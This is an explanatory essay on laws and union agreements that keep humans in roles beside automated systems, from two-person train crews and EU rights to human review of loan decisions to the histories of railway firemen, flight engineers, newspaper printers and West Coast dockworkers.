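# Guaranteed human roles beside automated systems: crew minimums, union contracts and rights to human review

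## What it means to guarantee a human role

Some laws and union contracts require that a person keep a job, a post or a decision that a machine could take over. In the United States, a 2024 Federal Railroad Administration safety rule, *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*, requires railroads to put at least two crew members on most trains. In the European Union, if a computer turns down a consumer's loan application, the consumer can ask the lender to have a person step in. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, a legal briefing on the EU directive that creates this right, the applicant can demand an explanation, give their own view and request a review of the decision.

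A crew minimum puts a second person on the train before anything goes wrong, whereas a right to human review brings in the lender's reviewer only after an applicant has been refused and asks for a review. The review may well end in another refusal.

### Four kinds of guarantee

- A job guarantee is a promise that named workers keep employment or income, whatever work is left for them. Example: a port goes on paying its present crane drivers until they retire, although software now moves the cranes.
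- A presence guarantee is a rule that a set number of people be at the machine or on board. Crew minimums, such as the two-person train rule, are the main example.
- A decision guarantee is a rule that a person, not a system, must make or approve a given decision. Example: an insurer may let software sort its claims, but a doctor must sign every refusal.
- A review guarantee is a right to have a person look again at a decision a system has made. The loan applicant has one.

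An employer can fully keep any one of these promises without preserving what the others protect. The port in the example can remove the operators from its cranes the day after it signs, because it promised only pay. A railroad with two people aboard each train may let software set the speed and apply the brakes. If the insurer employs thirty doctors and finds that two can sign all the refusals, the decision guarantee does not protect the other twenty-eight jobs. A lender can honour every request for review with a very small staff, because most people who are refused will never ask for one.

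The guarantees also last for different lengths of time. A job guarantee covers particular people and ends when they leave, which is why it is often combined with attrition, the practice of cutting posts only as their holders retire or leave. A presence guarantee is attached to the post, so it also protects whoever holds that post next.

### Reasons for the guarantees, and the case against them

The most obvious reason to guarantee a human role is to protect workers' income. People have arranged their lives around a wage, and a job guarantee makes the employer share the gains from automation with the workers it would otherwise displace.

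The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Final Rule on Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) presents the second crew member on a train as a safety measure. The exceptions are consistent with that reason, since the rule allows one-person crews in certain operations that the regulator considers to pose no significant safety risk.

Accountability matters more when the machine's output is a decision about a person. Someone who signs a refusal can explain it, defend it in court and answer for it, and many people think that anyone who loses a benefit or a job is owed this. Fair treatment is a closely related reason for keeping a human role. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) writes that lawmakers hope human oversight will combine the consistency of software with a person's ability to respond to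 individual circumstances. Fraud detection software may flag a huge sum that a clerk would recognise as a misplaced comma. It may also mark down an applicant who left the address blank because it is protected.

A guaranteed role also gives a union bargaining power. If a crane cannot legally move without a union member in it, the union can stop the port, and that threat strengthens its position in negotiations over wages, pensions and everything else. Supporters of a guarantee have little reason to advertise this because outsiders respond to safety arguments and mostly not to arguments about leverage, though the same rule can serve both purposes.

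The standard objection is that such rules make employers pay for work nobody needs, which critics call featherbedding. When the train rule came out, the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade group, called it "unfounded and unnecessary", as Lassen (2024) reported in *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews (updated)*. The objection is serious. If one person with modern equipment can run a train as safely as two, the railroad gains nothing by paying a second. Shippers pay higher rates, some of them move their freight to trucks, and the railroad has less reason to invest in new equipment when it cannot collect the savings. The second crew member could also be doing useful work elsewhere.

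Decision and review guarantees face a different form of the objection, that a required human step may add delay, cost and the reviewer's own prejudices to a process that was working. Organisations often buy software because they expect it to do better than their experts. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out the irony that the people whose imperfections the software was meant to overcome then supervise it.

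How strong the objection is depends on the reason for the guarantee. A crew member who has little to do on an ordinary day may still be worth having in an emergency, so the dispute over a crew minimum should depend on how often emergencies happen and what a second person does in them, not on how many hours that person is idle. With a job guarantee, both sides may agree that the work no longer exists. They are then arguing about who should bear the cost of its loss, and a critic can fairly ask whether a cash payment would do the same for less money.

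### Meaningful control

A person can hold a guaranteed post and sign everything the rule requires without being able to change anything. Regulators are aware of this, and *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines that require oversight to be more than "a token gesture" and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

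Meaningful control here means that a person has the information, time, skill and authority to change what the system does, and can do so without being penalized. It is a matter of degree, and a stop button that is enough for a factory robot would be little help to someone reviewing visa applications. An outsider, such as a union representative, an inspector or a judge, can check for each of the five conditions separately.

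A reviewer needs information about what the decision depends on, ideally including things the software did not take into account. A reviewer can learn almost nothing from a risk score of 0.5 with no explanation. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) suggests going through the process beside a reviewer to see what the screen shows. It also matters whether the reviewer can open the underlying file, correct a wrong entry and contact the applicant. The order of the material matters too, because a person who sees the label "potential fraudster" first will tend to interpret the rest of the file in light of it.

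No single amount of time is right for every review, and a decision that could lead to someone losing their home deserves more than a parking fine does. An outsider can estimate how long reviewers have for each file by asking for the daily quota, the number of files closed and any other duties reviewers have during the same hours. For example, a reviewer who must clear 210 files in a seven-hour shift has two minutes for each. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, includes a maximum workload per shift in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026).

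The most telling question about skill on the Dutch list is probably whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm. Giving them some cases without the algorithm's answer would test this. Reviewers also need to know at least which factors the algorithm uses and how often it is wrong, and training records will show whether anyone has told them. In a field like medicine, where one person may not be able to master both the subject and the algorithm, the Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests a team.

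An outsider has to check whether the reviewer has authority both on paper and in practice. Authority on paper is a job description that says the reviewer may override the system. Checking it in practice means following an override through to see whether the letter sent to the applicant actually changed. Sterz and colleagues use "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to work, such as a stop button that does nothing or human input that the workplace ignores by default. Lack of instruction can have the same effect. In one of the Dutch regulator's invented examples, a manager receives an automatic warning about an underperforming employee and sees immediately that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to change the record.

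Freedom from penalty is the hardest of the five to see from outside. An employer can discourage overrides without forbidding them. If accepting the machine's answer takes one click and rejecting it takes a written report, a tired reviewer will accept it. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives fear of consequences, explicit or implicit, as a reason why people with formal power to override do not use it. An inspector can compare the paperwork for the two choices, read the disciplinary records and talk to reviewers without their managers in the room. Reviewers' work should still be checked. The Dutch regulator wants employers to assess the quality of reviewers' decisions, but warns that monitoring can itself make people less willing to challenge the algorithm.

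A reviewer could have all five and still do the job badly. Sterz and colleagues give four conditions: causal power over the system, adequate knowledge, self-control and "fitting intentions". The first two largely overlap with the list above, but the other two add to it. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, which anyone can lose during a long, uneventful shift. Intentions matter because a reviewer may have a reason to prefer the wrong answer, as when a hiring manager whose task is to find the best candidates also has to watch for unfairness in the software that ranks them. It therefore matters what else the employer wants from the reviewer.

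### Automation bias, rubber stamps and blame

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People may fail to act because the machine gave no alert, or they may follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. The EU's AI Act uses the term in a provision, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, under which the people who oversee high-risk AI systems must be able to remain aware of this tendency. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is especially likely when a system works well, because it is then rational to turn one's attention to other tasks. Laziness is therefore a poor explanation of the bias, and staying alert for a machine's rare mistakes gets harder as the machine improves.

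A rubber stamp is a person whose approval a rule requires but who in practice almost never changes the result, even when it is wrong. Someone who approves everything a faultless system produces is not a rubber stamp in this sense, though one might ask why their approval is needed.

The override rate, the share of a system's outputs that the human reviewer changes, is the obvious statistic to collect, but it is easy to misread. Suppose software decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer who changes 5 results has an override rate of 0.5 per cent and has let at least 45 errors through. If the software gets only 5 wrong, the same rate could mean that the reviewer corrected all five errors, or that the reviewer changed five correct decisions and missed every error.

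The rate is therefore of little use without information on how often the system errs and which results the reviewer changed. The Dutch Data Protection Authority treats it as a starting point for investigation and suggests a more direct test, in which the organisation adds deliberate errors to the reviewer's cases and counts how many the reviewer corrects. The EDPS checklist includes a similar exercise that records both accuracy and speed. A very high override rate is also a bad sign. It may mean that reviewers distrust a sound system or that the system is too poor to use. In the second case, the EDPS would keep it out of service until its makers have fixed it.

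When a system fails, the person beside it may take the blame whether or not they could have prevented the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and the reputation of those who built and bought it.

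This is a problem for anyone who supports a guarantee on grounds of accountability. Sterz and colleagues count people as morally responsible for an outcome only if they had the power to affect it, knew enough about the situation and were in control of their own actions. A rule that requires a signature without securing these conditions provides someone to blame who may not be morally responsible, and the signatory might have been better off with no guarantee at all.

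### How contracts and statutes are enforced

A collective agreement is a contract between a union and an employer, and the two sides mostly enforce it themselves. If a port operator runs a crane without the driver the agreement calls for, the union files a grievance, a formal complaint that goes up through the levels of management. If that fails, the dispute usually goes to arbitration, where a neutral outsider whom both sides accept gives a binding ruling, which may order back pay or put the driver back in the crane. The threat of a strike backs up this process, but many American agreements forbid strikes while they are in force, so the threat is strongest when an agreement expires and the two sides have to negotiate the next one.

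A statute binds employers who never agreed to it. The legislature commonly leaves the details to a regulator, which writes rules, inspects workplaces and penalises breaches. The Federal Railroad Administration enforces its rules partly through fines, and it collected more of them in 2025, according to Progressive Railroading's *FRA collected increased rail safety fines in 2025*. Where the law allows it, people can also sue an employer or lender that has ignored their rights. Companies can ask a court to strike a rule down. The rail industry challenged the two-person crew rule, but a divided appeals court upheld it in August 2026, according to Law360's *Split 11th Circ. Upholds FRA's Train Crew Size Rule*.

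In practice, it matters who has to start the process. A crane driver has a union with officers and lawyers who watch for breaches as part of their job. A loan applicant has to learn that the right to review exists, work out that a computer was involved and then request the review alone. Green expects that many applicants will have neither the knowledge nor the means to do this.

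## Railway firemen and flight engineers, 1907–1981

Crew minimums on American trains go back to the "full-crew" laws that many states passed in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Arkansas passed one in 1907 for freight trains of 25 cars or more on railroads with at least 50 miles of line. Each train had to carry an engineer (the driver), a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen, and the railroad risked a fine of $100 to $500 for every train it ran without a full crew. A second law in 1913 required six men for switching (sorting and moving cars) across public roads in the larger towns. In *Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific Railroad Co. v. Hardin*, the federal judge Henley (1967) found that only one other state, Indiana, required as many as six men, and only on longer trains.

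Part of the safety case was that a railroad saves the wages of anyone it leaves off a train, while the crew and the public bear much of the added risk. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Engineers v. Chicago, R. I. & P. R. Co* (1966) suggested that states like Arkansas may have doubted that railroads would pay for enough workers unless the law made them. Brakemen also had emergency duties. If a long train stopped unexpectedly, someone had to walk back to warn the next one, and if the air brakes failed, someone had to set the hand brakes.

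The railroads replied that machinery had already taken over the third brakeman's work. With automatic couplers, nobody had to step between cars to join them, and air brakes let the engineer stop the whole train from the cab. The Arkansas legislature had foreseen this argument, and its law applied "regardless of any modern equipment" of either kind. The Rock Island railroad ran trains with two brakemen anyway, and the state prosecuted it.

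The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Chicago, R. I. & Pac. Ry. Co. v. Arkansas* (1911). The justices reasoned that a state could regulate crews for safety until Congress chose to do so, and that a court should strike down such a law only if it was arbitrary or had no real relation to its purpose. They acknowledged that the law's necessity was debatable, and they did not find that a third brakeman made trains safer.

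The penalties did not apply during a strike. This exemption fits badly with the safety case, since a short-handed train is no safer when the missing men are on strike. It also kept the brakemen from using the law to halt freight by walking out, because the legislature did not want to give the unions that much power.

### The fireman's job after the fire had gone

The need for a fireman was not in dispute in 1911. On a steam engine he fed the fire, maintained steam pressure and watched the water level, because a boiler that ran low could explode. He also kept a lookout on the left, where the boiler blocked the engineer's view. But the Arkansas laws listed the fireman by title, like the rest of the crew, so they still required one on later locomotives that had no fire to tend.

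Diesel locomotives spread from the 1930s. Emergency Board No. 154 (1963), one of the panels that presidents appoint to investigate rail disputes when a strike threatens, listed the fireman's remaining duties as keeping the left-hand lookout, passing signals to the engineer, and finding and correcting faults in the locomotive. Agnew (1952), in *The Diesel-Electric Locomotive and the Railway Employees*, recorded that the work on faults involved walking through the engine room to inspect it.

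At first only some railroads put firemen on their diesels. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen, the firemen's union, began signing agreements with individual railroads in 1933. Its 1937 National Diesel Agreement, signed with nearly all of them, put a fireman on practically every diesel. Emergency Board No. 154 could not determine what, if anything, the railroads had received in return. The agreement may have seemed a small concession in 1937, when almost every locomotive still ran on steam and needed a fireman anyway, but by the 1950s it covered most of the industry.

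The union then went further and asked for one fireman in the cab at all times and a second on every road diesel of up to four units, according to Emergency Board No. 70's *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (1949). Boards rejected this demand in 1943 and again in 1949. Agnew found that the mass displacement the union feared had not happened by 1952, partly because train crews were paid by the hour or by the mile, whichever came to more.

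The guarantee also protected some firemen less than others. The Brotherhood did not admit Black firemen, although it bargained on their behalf, and in the South it used its contracts to push them out of their jobs. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled in *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad* that a union bargaining for a whole craft had to represent everyone in it fairly. In 1949 A. Philip Randolph, the labour and civil rights leader, petitioned to intervene in the diesel hearings on behalf of a committee organising Black firemen, but Emergency Board No. 70 rejected the petition.

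### Award 282

In 1959 the railroads gave notice that they wanted to decide for themselves when a freight or yard diesel needed a fireman. They were losing traffic to trucks, buses and aircraft, and they claimed that featherbedding cost them $500 million a year, according to Time's *Railroads*. The railroads and the unions agreed to put the matter to a presidential commission with five members from each side and five from outside. After 96 days of public hearings, the outside members recommended in February 1962 that the railroads gradually eliminate the jobs of the more than 40,000 firemen on freight and yard engines. The railroads accepted the report with some reluctance, but the unions did not accept it.

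By July 1963 both sides had exhausted the procedures of the Railway Labor Act, the federal law on rail disputes. The railroads were about to impose new rules, and the unions were expected to strike. That August Congress passed a law sending the dispute to binding arbitration, the first time it had done so to prevent a national rail strike. The railroads named two arbitrators, the unions two and the president three. The arbitrators issued their decision, Award 282, in November.

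The award allowed the railroads to abolish 90 per cent of firemen's posts in freight and yard service. The union could choose which crews kept the other 10 per cent, on grounds of safety or excessive workload. *Bhd. of R.R. Trainmen v. The Akron & Barberton Belt R.R. Co* (1968), a federal appeals ruling by the D.C. Circuit on the aftermath, describes what happened to the firemen. Those with more than ten years of service could stay until they died, retired or resigned. Those with between two and ten years could also stay, unless the railroad offered them a comparable job. Those with less than two years received severance pay, in some cases six months' wages.

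The arbitrators had in effect replaced most of a guarantee that trains would carry firemen with a guarantee that protected firemen would have jobs. When firemen went to court over what they had been promised, Holtzoff (1966), in *Bangor & Aroostook Railroad v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen*, ruled that a protected fireman had a right to work as a fireman somewhere in his seniority district, the area within which his years of service counted, but no right to any particular train.

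Holtzoff imagined a district with 50 firemen's posts, of which the railroad had to keep 15 filled. These might be on passenger trains, on trains covered by a state full-crew law, or among the union's 10 per cent. When one of those 15 firemen retired, the railroad could replace him with a protected fireman from the other 35 posts and leave that man's old post empty. It had to offer the move in order of seniority, and if nobody wanted it, the most junior man had to take it. The railroad never needed to hire a new fireman while it had protected ones to move. Holtzoff accepted that this would cause some hardship.

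Although the plan relied on attrition, the railroads had already removed 18,000 firemen by the time of the D.C. Circuit's ruling. They had paid about $36 million in separation benefits and found comparable jobs for 1,200. Emergency Board No. 177 (1970) reported that about 20,000 firemen remained in 1970, including those on passenger trains. So fewer than half the posts had gone after six years, even though the award allowed the railroads to eliminate nine in ten. The protected men and state laws each accounted for part of the gap. A railroad spokesman had told the Senate in 1963 that full-crew laws in 13 states protected 25.9 per cent of the freight and yard posts.

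The award lasted only two years. When it expired in 1966, the union expected the old agreement to take effect again and restore the lost posts, but the D.C. Circuit ruled that the smaller crews were the new status quo. Under the Railway Labor Act, working rules stay in force until the parties change them by the proper procedure. The same reasoning preserved the lifetime jobs of the protected firemen.

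### What the accident figures could show

Railroads removed thousands of firemen within a few years, so any effect on safety should have shown in the accident figures. Between 1964 and 1966, railroad accidents rose, but the number of people killed or hurt in them fell. Both trends had started before the award. Henley concluded that the cuts had made no substantial difference to safety, except that fewer employees were on duty to be hurt.

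That exception makes the casualty figures hard to use, because they can improve simply when fewer people ride the trains. The accident count is little better, since traffic, speeds and train lengths were also changing. A fair test would compare similar trains on similar lines, with and without firemen. The award left firemen on only some crews, but the union had picked those crews because it thought their work was dangerous or too heavy, so more accidents among them would not show that firemen were useless. Arkansas's 17 short railroads, which the state laws exempted, ran with smaller crews and apparently had no safety problems. However, at least one had a top speed of 35 miles an hour, while trains on the longer lines could reach 65 or 75.

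Henley wrote for a three-judge panel deciding whether Arkansas could keep its full-crew laws now that every locomotive in the case was a diesel. The judges found that firemen and third brakemen had generally stopped performing significant safety functions by the mid-1950s, if not earlier. They thought any benefit from a third lookout was too small and speculative to justify the cost, and they struck the laws down.

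The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them a year later in *Firemen v. Chicago, R. I. & P. R. Co* (1968). Railroad workers had testified about specific occasions when a fireman on lookout helped prevent a serious accident. The statistics were inconclusive, and the justices thought a court could not resolve that doubt against the legislature, or put a dollar value on the extra safety and weigh it against the railroads' costs. The railroads' figure of $7.6 million a year was also too high, because it counted the wages they would save but ignored new expenses such as overtime and the allowance for engineers who worked without a fireman.

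The arbitrators and the Supreme Court could reach opposite results from much the same evidence without contradicting each other. The arbitrators had to decide whether freight diesels generally needed a fireman, while the justices had to decide only whether a legislature could reasonably think so, which is a much easier test for a crew minimum to pass. Arkansas's voters had also decisively rejected a proposal to repeal the laws in 1958.

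### Were the firemen featherbedding?

The arbitrators' first finding was that nothing in the record showed that firemen "are being paid to do nothing", and they called the accusation irresponsible. The railroads had conceded to Emergency Board No. 154 that most of the work firemen did on freight diesels was necessary, but argued that other people on the train could do it.

Firemen no longer had a fire or boiler to tend. They also had little work to do on the engine while the train was moving, since by the 1960s the crew could make almost every adjustment with switches and buttons.

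Keeping a lookout was real work, but on a freight train the head brakeman usually rode in the cab and could do it. On a passenger train only the engineer and the fireman were in the cab, and the railroads accepted that the fireman should stay. Both sides wanted a second person in the cab, which is strong evidence that the trains needed one, and they disagreed about paying for a third. The unions reasonably answered that the brakeman had his own job, and that when he climbed down to throw a switch, the engineer was alone.

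Whether an engine needed a fireman to take over in an emergency depended on its equipment. A dead-man control would stop the train if the engineer collapsed and let go of it. The arbitrators thought firemen clearly necessary on yard engines that lacked a fully working dead-man control, as a substantial share of the engines in Arkansas did. An inspector could at least settle this question by looking in the cab.

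Employing firemen also trained future engineers, and by 1970 the union was presenting figures on a shortage of engineers. This was a good reason to train people, but it did not require a fireman on every train.

Critics could also point to a study by the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator. According to Time, it found that train crews had worked only 57 per cent of their paid hours in 1958, down from 64 per cent in 1947. But the mileage pay that Agnew described can produce such a figure without anyone being idle. If 100 miles counts as an eight-hour day, a crew that covers the distance in four and a half hours has worked 56 per cent of its paid time, and a faster crew has worked even less. The figure may be evidence that the pay rules were out of date, but not that firemen were unnecessary.

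The charge was unfair to the firemen, who did useful work, but largely fair as a criticism of the 1937 agreement, which put a fireman on nearly every diesel regardless of who else was in the cab.

It was harder to identify the trains that did need a fireman. Emergency Board No. 154 thought that "safety" and "hardship" meant little apart from actual situations. It suggested letting a railroad leave a post empty when the holder left, then requiring the union to show that the vacancy was dangerous or put too much work on the rest of the crew. A neutral referee could rule on typical cases to avoid a large number of disputes. Award 282 instead used a quota of 10 per cent, which was simpler to run and forced the union to choose its most important posts, but there was no particular reason for that figure.

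### The third seat in the cockpit

As airliners grew larger, their crews gained a similar post, the flight engineer. The engineer sat behind the two pilots, usually at a side panel, and looked after the engines and the fuel, electrical, hydraulic and pressurisation systems. The work was constant on large piston-engined aircraft, where the engineer adjusted the engines, moved fuel between tanks to keep the aircraft balanced, and traced faults while the pilots flew.

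From December 1948 a federal rule required a flight engineer on four-engined airliners with a maximum take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. The rule exempted the 73,000-pound Douglas DC-4 but covered its larger successor, the DC-6. Weight was easy to check and hard to dispute, but it was only a rough guide to the crew's workload. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the threshold with a workload test. Manufacturers had to show that the proposed crew could manage six functions: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running the engines and systems, and making command decisions.

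By then the unions had fought for years over who should sit in the third seat. Many flight engineers had trained as mechanics and had their own union, the Flight Engineers' International Association. When jets arrived in the late 1950s, the Air Line Pilots Association insisted that the third crew member be a qualified pilot. Some airlines gave in to both unions and flew with three pilots and an engineer. The fourth person was there mainly because both unions claimed the same seat, so this was closer to featherbedding than anything on the railroads.

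Flight engineers walked out at several airlines in February 1961. President Kennedy appointed a commission under Nathan Feinsinger, a law professor who later sat on Emergency Board No. 154. The commission recommended that crews have three members, that the airlines pay to train the engineers as pilots, and that the engineers have first claim on the third seat. Most of the airlines settled on similar terms over the next few years.

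Smaller jets then raised the question of whether a third crew member was needed. The DC-9 entered service in 1965 with two pilots. The Boeing 737, which followed, was also designed for two, but the pilots' union secured a third at United and some other airlines. For more than a decade, some airlines flew the 737 with three pilots while others flew it with two.

The dispute came to a head over the DC-9-80, a stretched model that weighed up to 140,000 pounds at take-off. The FAA approved it for two pilots in 1980, while Boeing's 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310 were in development. The pilots' union threatened a nationwide stoppage in March 1981, then called it off when the Reagan administration agreed to a task force, whose findings the union promised to accept. John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, led the task force, and the other members were a NASA test pilot and an Air Force general.

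The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement reported that July. It concluded that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify adding a third. It expected the same of the new Boeing and Airbus models. The task force cited the accident record, in which jets with two-person crews had done no worse than those with three. It also reasoned that two pilots could handle the workload from their own seats, because designers had simplified the aircraft's systems and automated much of their management.

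The union's best argument was that another person could look out for other aircraft and catch the pilots' mistakes. Two accidents in 1978 show the limits of this argument. Over San Diego, a Pacific Southwest Airlines Boeing 727 with four people in the cockpit, including an off-duty captain, hit a small Cessna after controllers had warned the crew about it. Near Portland, Oregon, a United DC-8 ran out of fuel while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem, although the flight engineer had told him that fuel was getting low. Accident investigators blamed the captain for not responding and the other two crew members for not making their concern clear enough. The engineer had no authority to end the flight, and airlines began training crews to speak up and captains to listen. The two crashes show that guaranteeing a person's presence does not by itself provide meaningful control, though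 they cannot show how many other crashes a third person prevented.

The decision left flight engineers in place on aircraft built for a crew of three, such as the 727, the DC-10 and the early 747s, and their posts disappeared only as airlines retired those aircraft. Boeing converted 767s that it had begun building with a third crew station to two-pilot cockpits, but the Australian airline Ansett still took its 767s with flight engineers because the unions there had insisted.

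### Evidence, cost and political power

Politics decided the matter in Arkansas, where voters had voted for the full-crew laws and the courts deferred to the legislature. Evidence had some influence in New York, where the state's Public Service Commission studied the full-crew laws and recommended in 1960 repealing all three. In 1966 the legislature repealed two and kept the one that required a fireman in the cab.

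Cost and competition did more than the safety evidence to determine when the diesel fireman's post would go. If Henley was right that the safety case for the post had collapsed by the mid-1950s, the post lasted about a decade longer. It went when the railroads became desperate enough to risk a national strike and Congress was unwilling to allow one. The evidence helped the arbitrators decide how many posts could go, and the threat of a strike gave the union strong leverage to seek protection for the people who held them.

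The union tried to win back many of the 18,000 lost posts. The railroads estimated that this would raise the annual cost of firemen from $179 million to $412 million, about two-thirds of the industry's net operating income in 1969. They also estimated that they had already saved more than $1 billion. Emergency Board No. 177 heard medical testimony about the stress on engineers who worked alone and studied charts linking the cuts to higher accident rates, but did not find the new evidence compelling. It also thought that imposed solutions had failed and that only a negotiated agreement would last.

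A bargain had become easier in 1969, when the firemen joined the brakemen, conductors and switchmen to form the United Transportation Union, because the men who lost the lookout job and the men who took it over now belonged to the same union. Their negotiators had tentatively agreed to combine the two jobs, hire no new firemen and let the existing ones leave by attrition. The board based its recommendations on that plan and asked the union to stop opposing the repeal of state full-crew laws. The parties finally settled in 1972, again on the basis of attrition. Crews kept shrinking, from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026).

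Evidence mattered most in the cockpit dispute. Airlines had been flying jets with two pilots for about 15 years, so the task force had a record to judge by, which the railway arbitrators never had. Savings also mattered, because airlines and manufacturers had a great deal of money at stake in the new jets. But the pilots' union had agreed in advance to accept the task force's findings, and it did.

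## Printers and dockworkers trade work rules for job security, 1947–2008

Unlike the railway firemen, whose terms were set by arbitrators, newspaper printers and West Coast dockworkers negotiated directly with their employers. Their work rules cancelled out much of the saving from new machinery, and both groups eventually gave up those rules in exchange for guaranteed jobs or income.

### Bogus type

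The printers' oddest rule concerned advertisements. From about 1890 newspapers used the Linotype, a keyboard machine that cast whole lines of type in metal. After its printers had set an advertisement, a paper could press the type into cardboard to make a mould called a mat. Other papers could use a copy of the mat to cast the same advertisement at little or no cost, which left their own printers with nothing to set.

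The International Typographical Union (ITU) got publishers to agree that their printers would set these local advertisements again anyway, at normal pay, when they had time to spare. Printers called this "setting bogus". The paper hardly ever used the new type, and printers usually threw it into a bin called the hell box to be melted down.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Newspaper Publishers Association v. National Labor Relations Board* (1953) reported that bogus took up 2 to 5 per cent of printers' time. Bogus cost the Rochester Democrat & Chronicle just over $5,000 a year, the Chicago Herald-American about $50,000 and the New York Times about $150,000. The rule also kept staffing up, because a paper with a backlog of bogus could not cut its workforce or turn away suitable extra printers. Some publishers had reason to like the rule, since a paper that had paid to set an advertisement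 did not want its competitors to get the same one for nothing.

The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 restricted what unions could do. The House of Representatives wanted it to ban featherbedding, meaning any rule that made an employer hire more people than it reasonably needed. Senator Robert Taft and his colleagues also disliked featherbedding, but they doubted that a court or an agency could decide how many workers were too many in hundreds of industries. The final act only stopped unions from exacting pay "for services which are not performed or not to be performed". Taft gave the example of a union that demands ten musicians where there is room for only six, and wants pay for the other four.

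The newspaper publishers' association filed charges against the ITU that November and lost in the Supreme Court in 1953, by six votes to three. The majority called bogus wasteful but held that the wages paid for a real service, because the printers had set the type and their employers had agreed to it. It left the question of whether the service was worth having to collective bargaining.

Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought the act allowed a union to insist on two men for one man's job, but he did not consider setting type that never reached a page a service to the newspaper. Justice Clark pointed out that, under the ruling, a union broke the law if its members were paid to stay at home, but not if they were paid to come in and set unused type, which also wasted lead, machine time and proofreading.

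The majority read the act better than Clark did, since Congress had considered a ban on unneeded jobs and dropped it, though Clark was right about the waste. After the ruling, a publisher who wanted to end bogus could not rely on this part of the act and would have to offer the printers something in return.

### Lifetime jobs for New York's printers

By the 1960s computers could do much of the typesetting. New York's printers belonged to Typographical Union No. 6, known as Big Six, and many papers elsewhere waited to see what it would accept. The New York Times first hoped to computerise in 1964. According to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019), the city's papers instead bargained away their right to new forms of automation in 1965, two years after a 114-day strike. Time magazine called the printers' new power a veto over automation machinery. The Newspaper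 Guild, another union at the papers, asked for the same veto but got only a promise that it would keep its jurisdiction over jobs connected with new machines.

The veto was valuable only while the papers needed printers to publish. In September 1973 Bertram Powers, the head of Big Six, went to a trade show disguised as an apprentice and asked about a photocomposition machine, which set type photographically. A salesman told him it was good enough to make union printers irrelevant. Big Six struck the Daily News the following May, but the paper could print two million copies a day without the union's printers, according to History of Information, an online history of media and computing.

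The two sides settled that summer. Time's *New York Goes Modern* reported that the printers voted 1,009 to 41 for an eleven-year contract that let the Times and the Daily News automate their production completely. In return, the publishers guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the Times, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. The guarantee was for life, so it would continue after the contract expired.

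The Times last used its 160 Linotypes for the issue of 2 July 1978. Many of its printers retrained to paste up pages from photographic type, but page-layout software later took over that work too. The printers with job guarantees stayed employed, but the papers had no reason to train successors.

Detroit's printers got a similar promise in 1974, but it protected them less well. They were among the 2,500 newspaper workers who went on strike in 1995. The unions offered to return unconditionally in February 1997, but two years later the papers had called back only 75 typographers, according to WSWS (1999), a socialist news site that sympathised with the strikers. The papers also indicated that they would not replace any who quit or retired. By then the printers' local represented about 130 compositors and had become part of the much larger Communications Workers of America (CWA).

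### What the West Coast dockworkers sold

On the Pacific docks, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) had built up its work rules since the 1930s under its president, Harry Bridges. *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) dates the union's change of policy to 1957, when its leaders decided to let employers buy out the rules. Trucks and railways were taking coastal cargo from ships, and the leaders thought the government might step in if they held out.

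The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) lists the work-rule changes the employers paid for. Three kinds of rule had slowed the work most.

- Sling loads. Since 1937 longshoremen had limited each load on the ship's hook to 2,100 pounds. The limit now applied only where the crew and the method had not changed since the two sides had agreed it.
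- Multiple handling. Cargo that arrived on a pallet had to touch the dock, and longshoremen might have to unstack it and stack it again before it went aboard. Under the agreement it could go straight to the ship.
- Gang sizes. The usual gang had eight men in the ship's hold. The minimum fell to four where machines moved the cargo, although loading by hand still required eight.

The employers also gained control over later changes. A company that introduced a new method had to discuss crew size with the union, but if they could not agree, the company could set the number while the dispute went through the grievance procedure. During that time the men had to keep working as directed. They could stop work only over a genuine health or safety problem, and the union promised not to use safety as a "gimmick".

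The union gave up most of its say over how members did the work, but it kept two protections. Employers could not speed up the work to the point where it became onerous for an individual. They could decide that a task on the dock did not need doing, but if it did, they had to give it to a longshoreman.

In return, the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a jointly run fund, on top of $1.5 million they had already set aside, for a total of $29 million. Part of the money paid for retirement and other benefits. The rest backed a guarantee to top up a man's pay if mechanisation cut his hours below an agreed level. The guarantee did not cover hours lost to a fall in trade, and it applied only to fully registered men already in the industry, "minus attrition".

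The employers' costs were capped. If the fund ran short, benefits would shrink in proportion, so the men bore the risk that machines would displace them faster than anyone expected. The employers could also withhold up to $13,650 for each day of an illegal stoppage.

### What happened to the work

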